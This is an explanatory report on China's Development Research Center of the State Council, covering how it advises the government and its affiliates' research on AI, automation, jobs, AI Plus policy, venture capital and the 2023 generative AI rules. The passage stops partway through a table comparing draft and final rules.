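# The Development Research Center of the State Council and its policy research on AI

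## What the Development Research Center is and how it advises the government

The Development Research Center of the State Council (国务院发展研究中心), or DRC, is a government research body in Beijing. It studies economic and social questions and advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party on policy. Its subjects include public finance, farming, industry, innovation and climate change, and several of them involve artificial intelligence (AI). DRC researchers have written about AI's effects on growth and jobs, the AI industry and how to regulate the technology. Every March the center hosts the China Development Forum, where officials and foreign executives discuss AI among other subjects. Much of the center's advice never becomes public, so outsiders who want to know its views on AI need to understand what kind of body it is and how its research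 circulates.

### A research body inside the government

The Development Research Center of the State Council (2026) describes its legal status as "a public institution directly under the State Council". In China, this category includes state bodies that provide services, such as schools, hospitals and research institutes, but not ministries. Nine of the center's ten listed duties end with the phrase "providing relevant consultations and recommendations". The tenth is to complete other tasks that the Central Committee and the State Council assign. None of the listed duties gives the center power to issue rules or grant licenses, so any influence it has on AI policy comes through people who have that power.

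As at a university, senior researchers help run the DRC's research. Their Academic Committee elects its own chairperson, approves key projects, sets topics for competitive bidding, picks the winning bids and reviews the findings. But the DRC has committed to implementing the Central Committee's decisions on policy research, and the State Council appoints its deputy heads, most recently Yang Zhengwei in March 2026, as GMT8 Press reported in *The State Council appointed and removed national staff* (2026). The president is also secretary of the Leading Party Members Group, the Party body that directs a state organization from within. The DRC's *About Us* lists all five vice-presidents as members of that group.

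The DRC has much less room than an independent think tank to choose its own questions or attack government policy in public. Jane Hayward, a research fellow at the London School of Economics, interviewed Chinese think-tank scholars and read the debates about think tanks in Chinese journals. She argues that Western observers too often make independence the key test and so miss a real political contest over China's internationalization and the influence of class power on national policy. Her argument is a good reason not to dismiss such bodies as mouthpieces, but their publications are still hard to interpret. When a DRC researcher praises a government program in print, the praise is weak evidence about the program, because the researcher probably never had the option of criticizing it openly.

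### Founding, mergers and leadership

The DRC counts 9 July 1980 as its founding date, although no body of that name existed then. The DRC's *DRC celebrates its 35th anniversary* (2015) traces the center to three State Council research centers that began work in 1980 and 1981, one on the economy, one on the economics of technology and one on prices. In June 1985 the State Council merged them into a single Economy, Technology, and Society Development Research Center. The center took its present name in January 1990, when it also took in some staff from the former central rural policy research office and from the State Council's Rural Development Research Center. An older description on the website of a Beijing physics institute (IHEP's *Development Research Center of the State Council*) puts the founding in 1981, probably because the three original centers did not all start in the same year.

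These mergers shaped the kind of organization the DRC became. *China's Economic Think Tanks*, a scholarly article on the institutes of the reform period, classes it as a "composite" organization, a type which it contrasts with institutes whose mostly young members shared a reform program and often had an older economist as patron.

Lu Hao became the center's Party secretary in June 2022 and also its president that July, according to the official résumé in the DRC's *Lu Hao* (2022). He still held both posts in July 2026, when the center updated his profile (DRC's *Lu Hao* (2026)). Lu, born in 1967, is more an administrator than a scholar. He studied economics at Peking University, worked his way up in a Beijing woolen mill, and around 2000 ran the Zhongguancun Science Park, the capital's technology district. He then became a vice-mayor of Beijing, head of the Communist Youth League, governor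 of Heilongjiang province and minister of natural resources. He also sits on the Party's Central Committee, one of the two bodies the center advises.

### The units that deal with technology

The center has seven research departments and eleven institutes. None of them is devoted to AI, and the subject falls between several.

The Department of Innovative Development has the remit closest to AI. The DRC's *Department of Innovative Development* (2026) lists digital technology, the digital economy, high-tech industries, and international competition and cooperation in science among its subjects. The department also carries out "techno-economic evaluations" of major science, technology and construction projects, judging whether they are technically sound and worth their cost. Ma Mingjie chaired a session on the industrial use of AI at the China Development Forum in March 2026, and the China Development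 Research Foundation's Chinese-language summary of the session, *人工智能产业化应用专题研讨会* (2026), lists him as the department's head.

The Department of Industrial Economy approaches technology through the firms and sectors that adopt it. The DRC's *Department of Industrial Economy* (2026) mentions industrial policy, digital transformation, supply chains, advanced manufacturing and "strategic emerging industries."

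Questions of regulation tend to go to the Institute for Public Administration and Human Resources. The DRC's *Institute for Public Administration and Human Resources* (2026) describes public policy, crisis management and social governance as central to the institute's work. Li Zuojun, its head in March 2026, chaired a forum session on AI governance, as Zhao, Wu and Xu (2026) record in *人工智能治理* ("AI governance"). The choice of Ma for the industry session and Li for the governance session suggests a division of labor, but two sessions at one event are weak evidence of a standing arrangement.

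The Institute for International Technology and Economy dates from November 1985 and follows and advises on scientific and technological developments abroad, according to the DRC's *Institute for International Technology and Economy* (2026). None of these four remits mentions AI by name, so readers have to look for the center's AI work under innovation, industry and governance.

### How research reaches decision-makers

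Some DRC studies begin as assignments. The DRC has a general duty to do what the Central Committee and the State Council ask, and its individual units also take work from other clients. The DRC's *Institute for Enterprise Research* (2026) requires the institute to complete tasks from the central authorities and projects arranged by the DRC first, and then allows it to advise local governments, large companies, public organizations and international institutions. The DRC's *Research of Public Administration and Human Resources* (2014) includes research programs "entrusted by government departments" in its list of activities. These documents are good evidence that commissioned work exists, but they don't give a ministry, date or title for any commissioned study of AI. A DRC researcher advising a company or a city is also not necessarily doing the work that goes to the State Council.

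Finished research can be submitted as an internal report, meaning a paper for leaders or ministries that the center does not publish, or publishes only later and in part. The DRC's *Information Center* (2026) describes the unit of that name, which is meant, among other duties, to "edit and submit the DRC's principal research outputs" and to collect and submit information on policy at home and abroad. The list of duties does not name the recipients, but they are presumably the Central Committee and the State Council, which the DRC exists to advise.

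The DRC has posted English summaries of some of its numbered working papers under the heading *Public Administration and Human Resources*, including No. 61 of 2016, on managing foreign talent in China, and No. 106 of 2016, on how Russia evaluates its policies. The second summary went online in early September, so if the numbering restarts each year, the center had produced more than a hundred papers in about eight months. Neither paper concerns AI, and it is unknown whether leaders saw them before the public did. Claims about what the center has privately told leaders about AI are therefore inference unless a named report supports them.

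The DRC also evaluates policies, including its own government's. Li Wei, then its president, said at the anniversary meeting in 2015 that the center had in recent years begun to evaluate policies before, during and after they were made and implemented. Before adoption, an evaluator tests whether a proposal is sound. During implementation, the evaluator checks whether ministries and provinces are following the policy, and afterwards whether it worked. The first kind of work was already an official function by 2013, when *Major Functions of DRC* listed taking part in the study and appraisal of development programs that other departments and localities propose. In the same year the Development Research Center of the State Council (2013) listed "innovation policy evaluation" among the research fields of its technology-policy department. Evaluating AI policy would fit within these mandates, but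 the mandates alone do not show that the center has done so.

The DRC can also advise through its people, though the evidence for this is more scattered and concerns individuals. Chinese ministries and Party offices write major documents in drafting groups, and a research body can lend staff to such a group. No documented case is available of the DRC lending a researcher to a group drafting AI policy. The nearest case is Li Zhijun, editor-in-chief of the center's journal *Management World*. The DRC's *Li Zhijun* (2018) lists him as a member of an advisory committee on the biotechnology industry at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and as a consultant to the science ministry on technology markets. Such an adviser may comment on a draft without writing any of it. Officials also move between the DRC and Party or government offices. Han Jun, a former vice-president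 of the DRC, was by 2015 deputy director of the office serving the Party's leading group on finance and economics, and Lu Hao came to the center from a ministry. These moves give the DRC contacts in relevant offices, but they don't show what the center and those contacts discussed.

Public articles are the easiest channel to document, but also the easiest to misread. In August 2026 a finance site published *“十五五”时期高水平对外开放面临的新形势新机遇新挑战* (隆, 2026), an article on China's opening to the world economy by Long Guoqiang, a DRC vice-president, with his post and Party rank in the byline. Long begins by quoting the Party's assessment of the international situation and urging readers to bring their thinking into line with it. He then makes an economic argument, using International Monetary Fund figures to show world growth slowing from an average of 4.3% a year in 2000–2007 to 3.7% in 2010–2019, with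 a forecast of 3.1–3.2% for 2023–2030. He includes weaker gains from technical progress among the causes. Readers can learn more about Long's own thinking from the causes he selects than from the opening, which restates the official line.

Other public statements explain a decision after the fact. This is called policy interpretation in Chinese, and it is one of the DRC's formal duties. When the government issued a rule on supply-chain security in 2026, Wang Minghui, who directs a research office in the Department of Industrial Economy, explained in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) that China remained vulnerable in core components, basic materials, high-end equipment and foundational software. In 2015 Li Wei explained a policy document on think tanks to the DRC's own newspaper, and the center reported the interview in English (Development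 Research Center of the State Council, 2015). Li (2016) later wanted the center to become a carrier of "national soft power", which involves persuading people as well as explaining policy.

An article's date therefore matters as much as its content in judging the center's writing on AI. If a researcher proposes a measure in January and the government adopts it in June, the researcher may have influenced the decision or may have known it was coming. An article explaining the measure in July is no evidence that the researcher influenced it.

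### Affiliates that publish and convene

Several bodies under the DRC publish or hold meetings in their own names. The most visible is the China Development Research Foundation (CDRF), which dates from 1997 and is registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. CDRF calls itself a national public foundation "under" the DRC, and China Daily, the state newspaper that presents the center's English website, says the DRC initiated it. CDRF runs social pilot projects, for example in child development, and conducts its own policy research. It also organizes the China Development Forum, which the DRC officially hosts, according to the forum's *About CDF*.

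*Management World* (管理世界) is an academic monthly on economics and management that the DRC has sponsored and managed since 1985. IQDS, a research institute at Wuhan University, reports that the journal ranked first among Chinese publications in its field. IQDS had a motive to praise the journal, since it was announcing that the journal had just published the institute's research on company productivity. The announcement also shows that university researchers with no post at the DRC write for the journal.

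The DRC has sponsored the daily newspaper *China Economic Times* (中国经济时报) since 1994. In 2013 the paper had 150 journalists, and its main readers were officials, scholars and entrepreneurs, according to China Daily's *China Economic Times* (2013). The DRC's book publisher, China Development Press, opened in 1989 and has since expanded into conferences and other media, according to the DRC's *China Development Press* (2026). These affiliates also work for one another, as when Press staff wrote the summaries of the 2026 forum sessions on AI and CDRF staff checked them before release. The DRC lists other periodicals too, including an almanac of the Chinese economy that has appeared since 1981.

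### Whose view a text represents

Because the DRC has so many outlets, it is sounder to credit each text to whoever signed it than to credit everything to "the DRC" or "Beijing". A CDRF report gives the view of the foundation and the report's authors. A paper in *Management World* gives the views of its authors, who may work at a university, and its publication shows only that the editors found it worth printing. A signed article by a DRC researcher is that researcher's own argument, even when the byline includes a senior post, although a vice-president is unlikely to stray far from what the leadership finds acceptable. Forum speeches give the views of the speakers, many of whom are foreign executives or officials from elsewhere. When the DRC writes a report jointly with another organization, the partners share responsibility for the text, and no single sentence can be assigned to one of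 them without further evidence.

Only a document that the center issues in its own name is an official DRC position. Even an official position is advice, which the State Council and the Central Committee are free to ignore.

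## Economic studies of innovation, automation and jobs

The DRC and its affiliates have studied AI mostly as part of two older economic questions: how China can sustain growth without a growing workforce, and what happens to workers when machines take over their tasks. The DRC studied growth in a joint report with the World Bank. CDRF studied the effects on workers in a report on jobs, and university economists have published articles on the same subject in *Management World*.

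### Slowing productivity growth

Staff of the World Bank and the Development Research Center of the State Council (DRC) wrote the joint report, *Innovative China* (2019). China Daily's *Workshop on cultivating new drivers of China’s economic growth held in Beijing* (2019) lists the Ministry of Finance as a third issuer. The World Bank and the DRC attribute China's growth of close to 10% a year over more than three decades to a growing labor force, migration from farms to cities, high investment and expanding exports, and argue that all four were fading or having less effect.

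Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of additional labor and capital. Suppose output grows 6% in a year, the capital stock grows 8% and the workforce does not grow. If capital earns half of national income, its growth accounts for half of 8%, or 4 percentage points, and the other 2 points are productivity growth. The remainder also includes the effects of measurement errors and idle factories, so it is a rough guide to technical progress. Even so, there is a clear slowdown in China, where a World Bank calculation puts productivity growth after 2008 at 1.1% a year, less than a third of the rate in the previous three decades.

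The World Bank and the DRC group their proposals under "three D's". Removing distortions means strengthening competition so that resources go where they produce most. For example, a bank may lend to a badly run firm because it expects the government to rescue that firm, leaving a better firm without a loan. Redirecting the loan would raise output without new capital. Diffusion means spreading existing advanced technology and management practices, and the partners saw much room for catching up in this area. Discovery means building the capacity to invent, which matters more as Chinese incomes approach those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

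None of these headings is specific to AI, but AI fits under two of them. A parts maker that installs an inspection camera already sold elsewhere is an example of diffusion, and a laboratory that trains a new kind of model is an example of discovery. The report also came out three years before ChatGPT. It is good evidence of how the DRC was willing to describe China's growth problem in public with a foreign partner, but weak evidence of what the DRC thinks about AI.

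### How many jobs are exposed

On 22 August 2018, CDRF and the venture capital firm Sequoia China released a report with the English title *Human Capital Investment in the AI Era*, according to The People Space's *Work must shift from labour-centric to innovation-driven*. Two researchers at the foundation wrote the main text (Yu and Li, 2018), drawing on visits to Suzhou, Dongguan and Hangzhou between November 2017 and January 2018, surveys by local governments, and background papers from companies and universities.

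They took their national figures from other studies. The economist Chen Yongwei had applied a method devised by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford to more than 400 Chinese occupations. Frey and Osborne treat a job as harder to automate the more it requires social intelligence, creativity, and skilled perception and handling. Chen estimated that AI could affect 70% of occupations, or about 60% excluding farming. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, expected automation to displace 40 to 45 million full-time workers between 2016 and 2030 and to eliminate a fifth of manufacturing jobs. In its faster scenario, nearly 100 million people would have to change occupation.

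These estimates differ more than they appear to. China had 776 million people in work at the end of 2017, so McKinsey's main figure is between 5% and 6% of them. Chen's 70% measures exposure, and an exposed occupation can lose some of its tasks without losing any workers. The job-loss estimate apparently comes from McKinsey's *Preparing China’s workforce for the post-industrial revolution*, a company paper for the 2018 China Development Forum. It had changed to 40 to 50 million when Zheng (2018) reported it in China Daily, in *AI automation to shake up labor market by 2030*.

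For finance, Yu and Li used a model by the Boston Consulting Group. The consultants extended employment growth from 2003–2014 to project a rise from 7.33 million finance jobs in 2017 to 9.93 million in 2027. This baseline matters a good deal because it assumes the sector would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The consultants then identified which tasks known AI techniques could do, and counted a job as disrupted if AI could take over more than two-thirds of its working time, including its core function. By that measure, 23% of the jobs would disappear or turn into something else. In the other 77%, AI would save about 27% of working time.

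The most optimistic estimate came from AliResearch, the research institute of the e-commerce company Alibaba. It studied merchants on Alibaba's platforms who used automated tools for customer service, shop design and data analysis. It found that the tools affected about 1.8 million jobs, of which 1.7 million became more productive and 96,000 could be replaced. Pay rose 9.7% for data analysts and 5.6% for customer service staff.

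AliResearch had an obvious interest in that result, and the same problem affects the whole project. Sequoia China, the project's sole sponsor, had invested in more than 30 AI companies and introduced the researchers to firms in its portfolio. One of them, the medical imaging company Infervision, appears in the report both in a box about Sequoia's investments and as a case study of AI in hospitals. Microsoft, IBM, LinkedIn and the tutoring company TAL also supplied background papers. These ties don't make the figures false, and companies had data that the foundation could not easily have collected. But the local surveys deserve more weight than a company's account of its own products.

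Despite the sponsorship, Yu and Li's recommendations do not all favor the industry. They recommend spreading AI through the economy under an "AI+" strategy, a name close to that of the government's later AI Plus program. They also recommend fewer subsidies and less official interference in ordinary commercial applications. But they want strict scrutiny of mergers that strengthen monopolies against the public interest, which would be unwelcome to large platforms and some of their investors.

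### When automation adds jobs

The local evidence shows why estimates of replaceable tasks are a poor guide to employment. A machine that does part of a worker's job reduces the labor needed for each unit of output (the displacement effect). If it also lowers costs, the firm may sell more and need more workers to make the extra output (the scale effect).

A firm with 100 workers that cuts labor per unit by 20% needs 80 workers to produce the same output. If output rises 30%, it needs 104 workers (80 × 1.3), but if output rises only 10%, it needs 88. Employment grows only if output rises by more than 25%, since 80 × 1.25 = 100.

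A firm that hires after automating can still reduce employment elsewhere. Suppose it has a rival of the same size that does not automate, and that all 30 units of its extra output are sold to the rival's former customers. The rival shrinks from 100 workers to 70, and total employment at the two firms falls from 200 to 174. A study of only the firms with robots would count the four jobs added at the first firm but miss the 30 lost at its rival.

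Yu and Li found both job losses and job gains in east coast factories. In Suzhou, 70% of surveyed firms that had adopted robots had cut staff, 20% had added staff and 10% had stayed the same. At ten large firms in nearby Kunshan, the number of ordinary workers fell 19%, while the number of skilled workers rose 18% and research staff 9%. In Hangzhou, 37 of 107 firms using AI had removed a total of 800 workers from production, but 539 of them moved to other posts in the same firm. The other 70 reported no cuts.

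Yu and Li give two different figures for the effect of automation on jobs in Dongguan. They credit a city program that supported more than 2,400 automation projects between 2014 and 2016 with reducing the number of front-line workers by 250,000. Elsewhere they write that automation in the city had released only about 80,000 people, when the city was short of 150,000 to 200,000 skilled workers. They do not reconcile the two figures, though the larger one may include vacancies that firms no longer needed to fill.

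They also count industrial automation as AI in a broad sense, so much of their factory evidence is about robot arms and automatic warehouses. The Shanghai economists Hu, Wang and Gao (2026) object to this practice across the field in *构建中国人工智能经济学自主知识体系的思考与建议*, a review of Chinese and foreign research. Many studies use the number of robots in a firm to measure its use of AI, but the three economists doubt that the two rise together. Robot counts also miss most services, where software does the work.

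Cause is even harder to establish. Many of the firms that Yu and Li visited automated because wages were rising and they could not find workers, so their headcount might have fallen even without robots. A firm with growing demand might have both bought robots and hired people to meet it. Researchers often try to isolate the effect of robots by looking at how fast the same industry adopted them in other countries, which should depend more on improvements in the machines than on how well one Chinese firm is doing. This method fails if a surge in global demand drives adoption in all of those countries. Yu and Li had no comparison of this kind, so their surveys can describe what happened after automation but not how much of it automation caused.

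Guo Kaiming's 2019 article in *Management World* is about labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers. According to Hu, Wang and Gao's summary, AI's effect on that share depends on how industries differ in how strongly their output responds to AI and how easily AI substitutes for other inputs.

Part of the reason is that AI can change the relative sizes of industries. If two industries are the same size, and one pays 60% of its income to workers and the other 40%, labor's overall share is 50%. If AI helps the second industry grow to 60% of the economy, the overall share falls to 48%. An economist would not see this shift by studying single firms, because neither industry has changed how it divides its own income.

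### The case for spending on people

Yu and Li thought the timing was good for China to automate. Services made up about 52% of the country's output in 2017, against 70–80% in the G7 economies, so they expected services to absorb workers who left the factories. The working-age share of the population had also been falling since 2010. They believed China should automate before its economy settled, because waiting would mean greater competition abroad and greater social pressure at home.

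Yu and Li made this conditional on workers being able to move, and their report is much more critical on that point. They cite a survey of 150,000 recent graduates who rated 35 skills by importance and by their own ability. The graduates fell short on every skill except mathematics. Vocational schools lost about 10% of their students before graduation, and some had a single computer-controlled lathe for several classes.

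The problems began in early childhood. When CDRF screened children under three in poor parts of Gansu, Guizhou and Xinjiang, between 19% and 56% had suspect or abnormal results, compared with no more than 10% in Shanghai. Yu and Li therefore want public money to go first to people, starting with preschool and infant care in poor villages. CDRF's existing work in child development may help explain this emphasis, but the screening figures still support it.

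The most far-reaching of Yu and Li's nine recommendations were on social insurance. They wanted unemployment insurance to cover all urban and rural workers, and migrants who lost factory jobs to keep their benefits when they returned home. They proposed small trials of a basic income, an unconditional cash payment, in poor villages, mining towns with depleted resources and places hit hard by industrial change. They also supported in principle what others call a robot tax, which they regarded as a tax on the owners of robots and so in effect on capital income. However, they formally recommended only early study of its ethical and legal basis.

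### Displacement before productivity gains

Eight years later, the large losses had not appeared in aggregate data. Zhang Junbin's China Youth Daily article *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026) cites an OECD survey of 8,000 firms in 14 countries. Of the firms using AI, 11% had cut jobs, but only 9% of those had done so because of AI, or about 1% of all the firms using AI. Adoption was still limited, at about 10% of firms in the United States and Canada and about 20% in the European Union and Britain.

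The kind of worker at risk had changed. Yu and Li expected AI to replace bank tellers and accountants, but they regarded digital skills as the most urgent training need, with programming languages such as Java and Python at the top of employers' lists. By October 2026 the labor economist Cai Fang was pointing to a fall in the hiring of new programmers. Cai belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a separate state research body, and his views are not the DRC's.

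Cai calls the present a "brief quiet period". He starts from the productivity J-curve, an idea that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed. When a major new technology arrives, firms spend heavily up front on reorganizing work and retraining staff. The gains come years later, so measured productivity may stall or dip before it climbs. Cai adds that firms can cut jobs during the dip. Workers then lose income before the economy has any gains to share with them, and their lower spending can hold back the recovery in productivity.

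A small example shows how this can happen even when each firm acts sensibly. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and AI allows 90 of them to make the same amount. The other ten find jobs in which each produces half a unit, raising total output to 105. If the software and reorganization use up resources worth 8 units, the economy is left with 97, down from 100. The firm still comes out ahead if each departing worker had cost it 0.9 units in wages, because it saves 9 and spends 8.

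Cai's case depends on the claim that AI pushes workers into worse jobs. He argues that earlier waves of technology hurt displaced workers, but the economy eventually created many new jobs. AI starts with relatively skilled work, so the people it displaces may have to take less skilled jobs. Cai had already described this in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024) as a reversal of the usual movement of labor toward more productive industries. It is also a problem for Yu and Li's plan to rely on services, since a programmer who becomes a courier is employed but less productive.

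Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, told the same 2026 meeting as Cai that firms saw large gains in tasks such as customer service, but that these did not add up to large gains for the company as a whole. Workflows were still changing, staff had to check AI output for errors, and many jobs contained few tasks that AI could do. If programmers spend a third of their time writing code, automating all of it saves at most a third of their time, although that limit rises as AI takes over planning and testing. There is less evidence for the second half. Weak hiring of new programmers is consistent with early displacement, but employers may also be waiting to see what the technology can do, as Cai acknowledges.

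His remedies have grown more specific. In a June 2026 article for Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai blames mismatched incentives. Replacing workers pays a firm immediately, while the benefits of creating jobs go mostly to society and mostly come later. He wants the government to use law, regulation and industrial policy to steer AI toward helping workers do more. He also proposes lifelong training funded mainly by the state, a gradual move from minimum wages to living wages, and an unconditional basic pension for all older people. According to Pekingnology, Cai now thinks job creation could eventually outpace job losses, a more hopeful view than his 2024 article might suggest.

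### The October 2026 employment Opinions

In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued Opinions on AI and employment, a type of government document that sets policy direction and assigns tasks but is not law. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), the Opinions contain 18 tasks in six areas and aim for "employment-friendly" development, a phrase Cai had used in June. The shared wording is not evidence that he influenced the text.

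Several tasks resemble what Yu and Li recommended in 2018. The General Office calls for special AI training programs, more help for people changing jobs, and better social insurance for workers in flexible and new forms of employment. It also calls for research on AI's effects on employment and an income distribution system suited to the technology. Xinhua's outline mentions neither basic income trials nor a universal pension, so it is less ambitious on social protection than the proposals by Yu and Li or by Cai.

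The Opinions are closer to Cai on the pace of change. Yu and Li wanted China to automate quickly while services could take in workers. The General Office still wants AI to create jobs and upgrade industry, but it also instructs officials to slow the replacement of workers and set up a mechanism for assessing the employment risks of AI applications. It also calls for a monitoring and early-warning system, with the labor and planning authorities coordinating the work.

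The risk assessment could be the most demanding of these tasks. An official reviewing a factory's plan would need to forecast sales as well as count replaceable jobs, because the same machine can leave a firm with 104 workers or 88, depending on how much the firm sells. Xinhua gives no threshold for unacceptable job losses and does not report whether officials could stop a firm from going ahead.

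## Researchers' articles on AI industry and regulation

DRC researchers' signed views on the AI industry are harder to find than the center's work on growth and jobs, and their views on regulation are even harder to find. The clearest recent statement by a serving researcher is Zhang Wenkui's short remark in July 2026 about smart devices. Two former leaders of the center, Wang Yiming and Ma Jiantang, spoke about innovation and investment the same year and used AI as one of several examples. Other researchers may have written more in specialist journals or internal reports, so the lack of a public position is weak evidence that the center has no position.

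Other people's views can also easily be mistaken for the DRC's. In July 2026 the center's newspaper, China Economic Times, published Gao and Zhang's *人工智能驱动下的新质生产力突破与挑战* (2026), a long article on AI and productivity, but both authors work at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a different state institute. Zhu Keli, who discusses AI policy in Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), founded an institute whose name begins with 国研, a common short form for the DRC, but the newspaper lists no post for him at the center. Ma Mingjie does hold a post there and chaired forum sessions on AI in March 2025 and March 2026, but chairing them does not by itself show his own position.

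### The AI Plus program

Zhang, Wang and Ma made their remarks in 2026, after the State Council (2025) had published the government's main policy on the use of AI, the AI Plus Opinions, on 26 August 2025. Their remarks therefore cannot show that the DRC shaped the Opinions. The Opinions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They make the National Development and Reform Commission responsible for coordination and give the DRC no task by name. Ten years earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, AI was only the eleventh item in the government's "Internet Plus" plan.

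The best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The Opinions don't specify what the 70% is a share of. Geopolitechs takes it to mean 70% of people in China, but other readings are possible and imply very different levels of progress. Economic Daily puts the number of generative AI users at more than 700 million in the first half of 2026, or about half the population. Among manufacturers above an official size threshold, more than 30% used AI by the end of September, but only 10.6% had used large models to change how they did business. The manufacturing figures leave out the smallest firms, which are likely to find adoption hardest.

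Many projects never get beyond a trial. Nearly half of AI Plus applications were still at the pilot stage in October 2026, according to China Business Herald's *突出赋能应用 “人工智能+”向纵深推进* (2026), which does not give a source for the figure. The State Council had planned national test bases and shared industry platforms to help. It also wanted suppliers to rent out models and agents as services, so that a small manufacturer could pay by the month without buying servers or hiring a team to train a model.

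The Opinions also cover the computing power, data and models that AI firms need. No signed DRC article on these subjects is available, so the positions below are the government's.

The State Council supports Chinese AI chips, the software that runs on them and very large computing clusters. It wants more computing capacity in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, and a better match between the supply of computing and demand for it. A planning official told Guangming Daily that by June 2026 national AI computing capacity was 2.8 times its level a year earlier (*“人工智能+”，解锁更多新可能*, 2026). This figure counts all installed capacity, whether or not customers were using it.

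Data is a harder problem because the State Council wants developers to have more of it and owners to earn something from it. The Opinions call for property and copyright rules suited to AI, the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects, and trials of paying for data according to the value it contributes. Suppose a model trained on 10 million articles earns its owner 100 million yuan, and the owner agrees to pay all of it to the writers. An equal split would pay 10 yuan per article. Splitting the money by contribution would require working out how much worse the model would be without each article, and for nearly all of them the difference would be too small to measure. The Opinions encourage firms to explore such methods but do not specify one.

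The State Council wants companies and universities to share AI models, tools and datasets openly, and encourages universities to count open-source work toward course credit and academic recognition. Guangming Daily quotes an industry ministry official who put worldwide downloads of China's open models above 10 billion by mid-2026. Downloads overstate use, since one person may download the same model many times. Developers cannot recall a model once others have copies, and the open-source passage of the Opinions sets no safety conditions for release.

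### Devices and basic research

At a Caixin roundtable on the device industry on 27 July 2026, Zhang Wenkui called for companies to combine smart devices with agents, according to the Securities Times report *国务院发展研究中心张文魁：推动智能终端与智能体融合发展* (2026). The 2025 targets name these two products. He also wanted stronger links between basic research, applied development and commercial sales. His reasons were that the "intelligent economy" was growing quickly and that agent technology had made important breakthroughs.

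The report is only a few lines long and does not explain why the combination would help. One likely reason is that an agent is more useful when it can open a phone's apps, read a calendar and make a payment. The device maker also benefits, because customers have a reason to replace their old phones.

But if officials count every phone with a built-in agent toward the 70% target, they will include phones whose owners never use the agent. An agent with access to payments and messages can also do more damage when it makes a mistake, and the report includes no comment from Zhang on who should bear the loss.

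A month earlier, Wang Yiming, a former deputy head of the DRC, argued at an investor relations forum in Shenzhen that China needed three changes to achieve its goal of original innovation. According to the Securities Times' summary, he said China should lead in more fields where it now follows, move from new end products to core technologies, and invent new technologies rather than combine existing ones. He wanted larger and steadier funding for basic research, and noted that China's leading technology companies were already changing how such research is done.

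Zhang's remark favors getting existing agents into products, while Wang's favors work that may not produce a product for years. A ministry with a fixed budget would act differently on their advice, although the two were not responding to each other and Zhang also mentioned basic research. The government's emphasis in October 2026 was closer to Zhang's. China Business Herald reported that a State Council meeting that month called for practical applications to drive technical innovation.

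The case for starting with applications is that users reveal faults quickly and sales help pay for the next version. Basic research is slower, and foreign competitors can also read the published results. Wang's point about core technologies partly counters this argument, because a company that builds good devices on someone else's chips or software can lose access to them. His remarks about leading companies also suggest that the state need not pay for all of the research.

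### State money and venture capital

Wang also believed that the financial system had to adapt as AI, semiconductors, robots and new energy pulled ahead of older industries. Ma Jiantang, a former Party secretary of the DRC, made more detailed proposals at a conference in Hefei in December 2026. His speech was about technology start-ups in general, but he linked the recovery of China's venture capital market to the rise of firms such as the AI developer DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, according to Zhang Hong (2026) in *国务院发展研究中心原党组书记马建堂：加快发展创投资本市场，要进一步畅通IPO通道*.

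According to Ma's figures, government and state-owned investors supplied more than 60% of newly raised venture money. He wanted them to behave more like venture investors, with longer assessment periods, more tolerance of failure and results judged across the whole portfolio instead of project by project.

How a fund is assessed can affect which companies it backs. Suppose a fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten start-ups. Seven fail completely, two return the original stake and one is eventually worth 150 million, so the fund has turned 100 million yuan into 170 million. An auditor who checks each investment separately will still find seven failures and 70 million yuan of lost public money. An official who expects that audit has good reason to choose established firms over young AI companies, even if the portfolio then earns less.

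Ma also criticized the terms that state investors impose on private fund managers. Some investors require the manager to invest a certain amount locally, guarantee a minimum return or arrange for someone to buy back the shares. A buyback clause makes an investment more like a loan, because the founders may owe the money just when their company is in trouble.

Tolerating failure is risky when the money is public, because a bad or corrupt investment can look like bad luck. A fund may also take ten years to produce a result, by which time the officials who chose the investments have moved on. Ma described many local funds as small, scattered and ineffective, and said that some local governments used them mainly to attract businesses. He wanted strict limits on new county funds, mergers among small funds, and more local money in funds run by higher levels of government. These changes would partly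 address the problem by leaving fewer funds to supervise, but it would still be difficult to judge officials within their terms of office.

Ma also wanted more money from pension and social security funds, government parent funds and foreign investors. Only foreign investment would clearly reduce the share of public money. He wanted investors to get their money back mainly through the stock market. In the first half of 2026, 1,732 of 2,503 exits from venture investments, or 69.2%, came through initial public offerings. He argued for steady growth in listings, balanced against the interests of others in the market, and for more funds that buy stakes from earlier investors. The Opinions of 2025 had already called for "patient capital" and better ways for investors to exit, so Ma was adding detail to an existing policy.

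### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's rules for generative AI are the best documented case of the government changing its mind about how strict to be. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which manages online information, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University compares the two versions in detail and describes the change as a sudden turn toward innovation.

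| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information | The same laws, plus the law on scientific and technological progress |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Using it to serve the public, with an exemption for organizations that develop or use it but offer no public service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
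| User identity | Providers must ask users for identity information | No such article, though the Cybersecurity Law may still require it |
| Data sources and algorithms | Providers must supply information that could affect users' choices | A looser duty |

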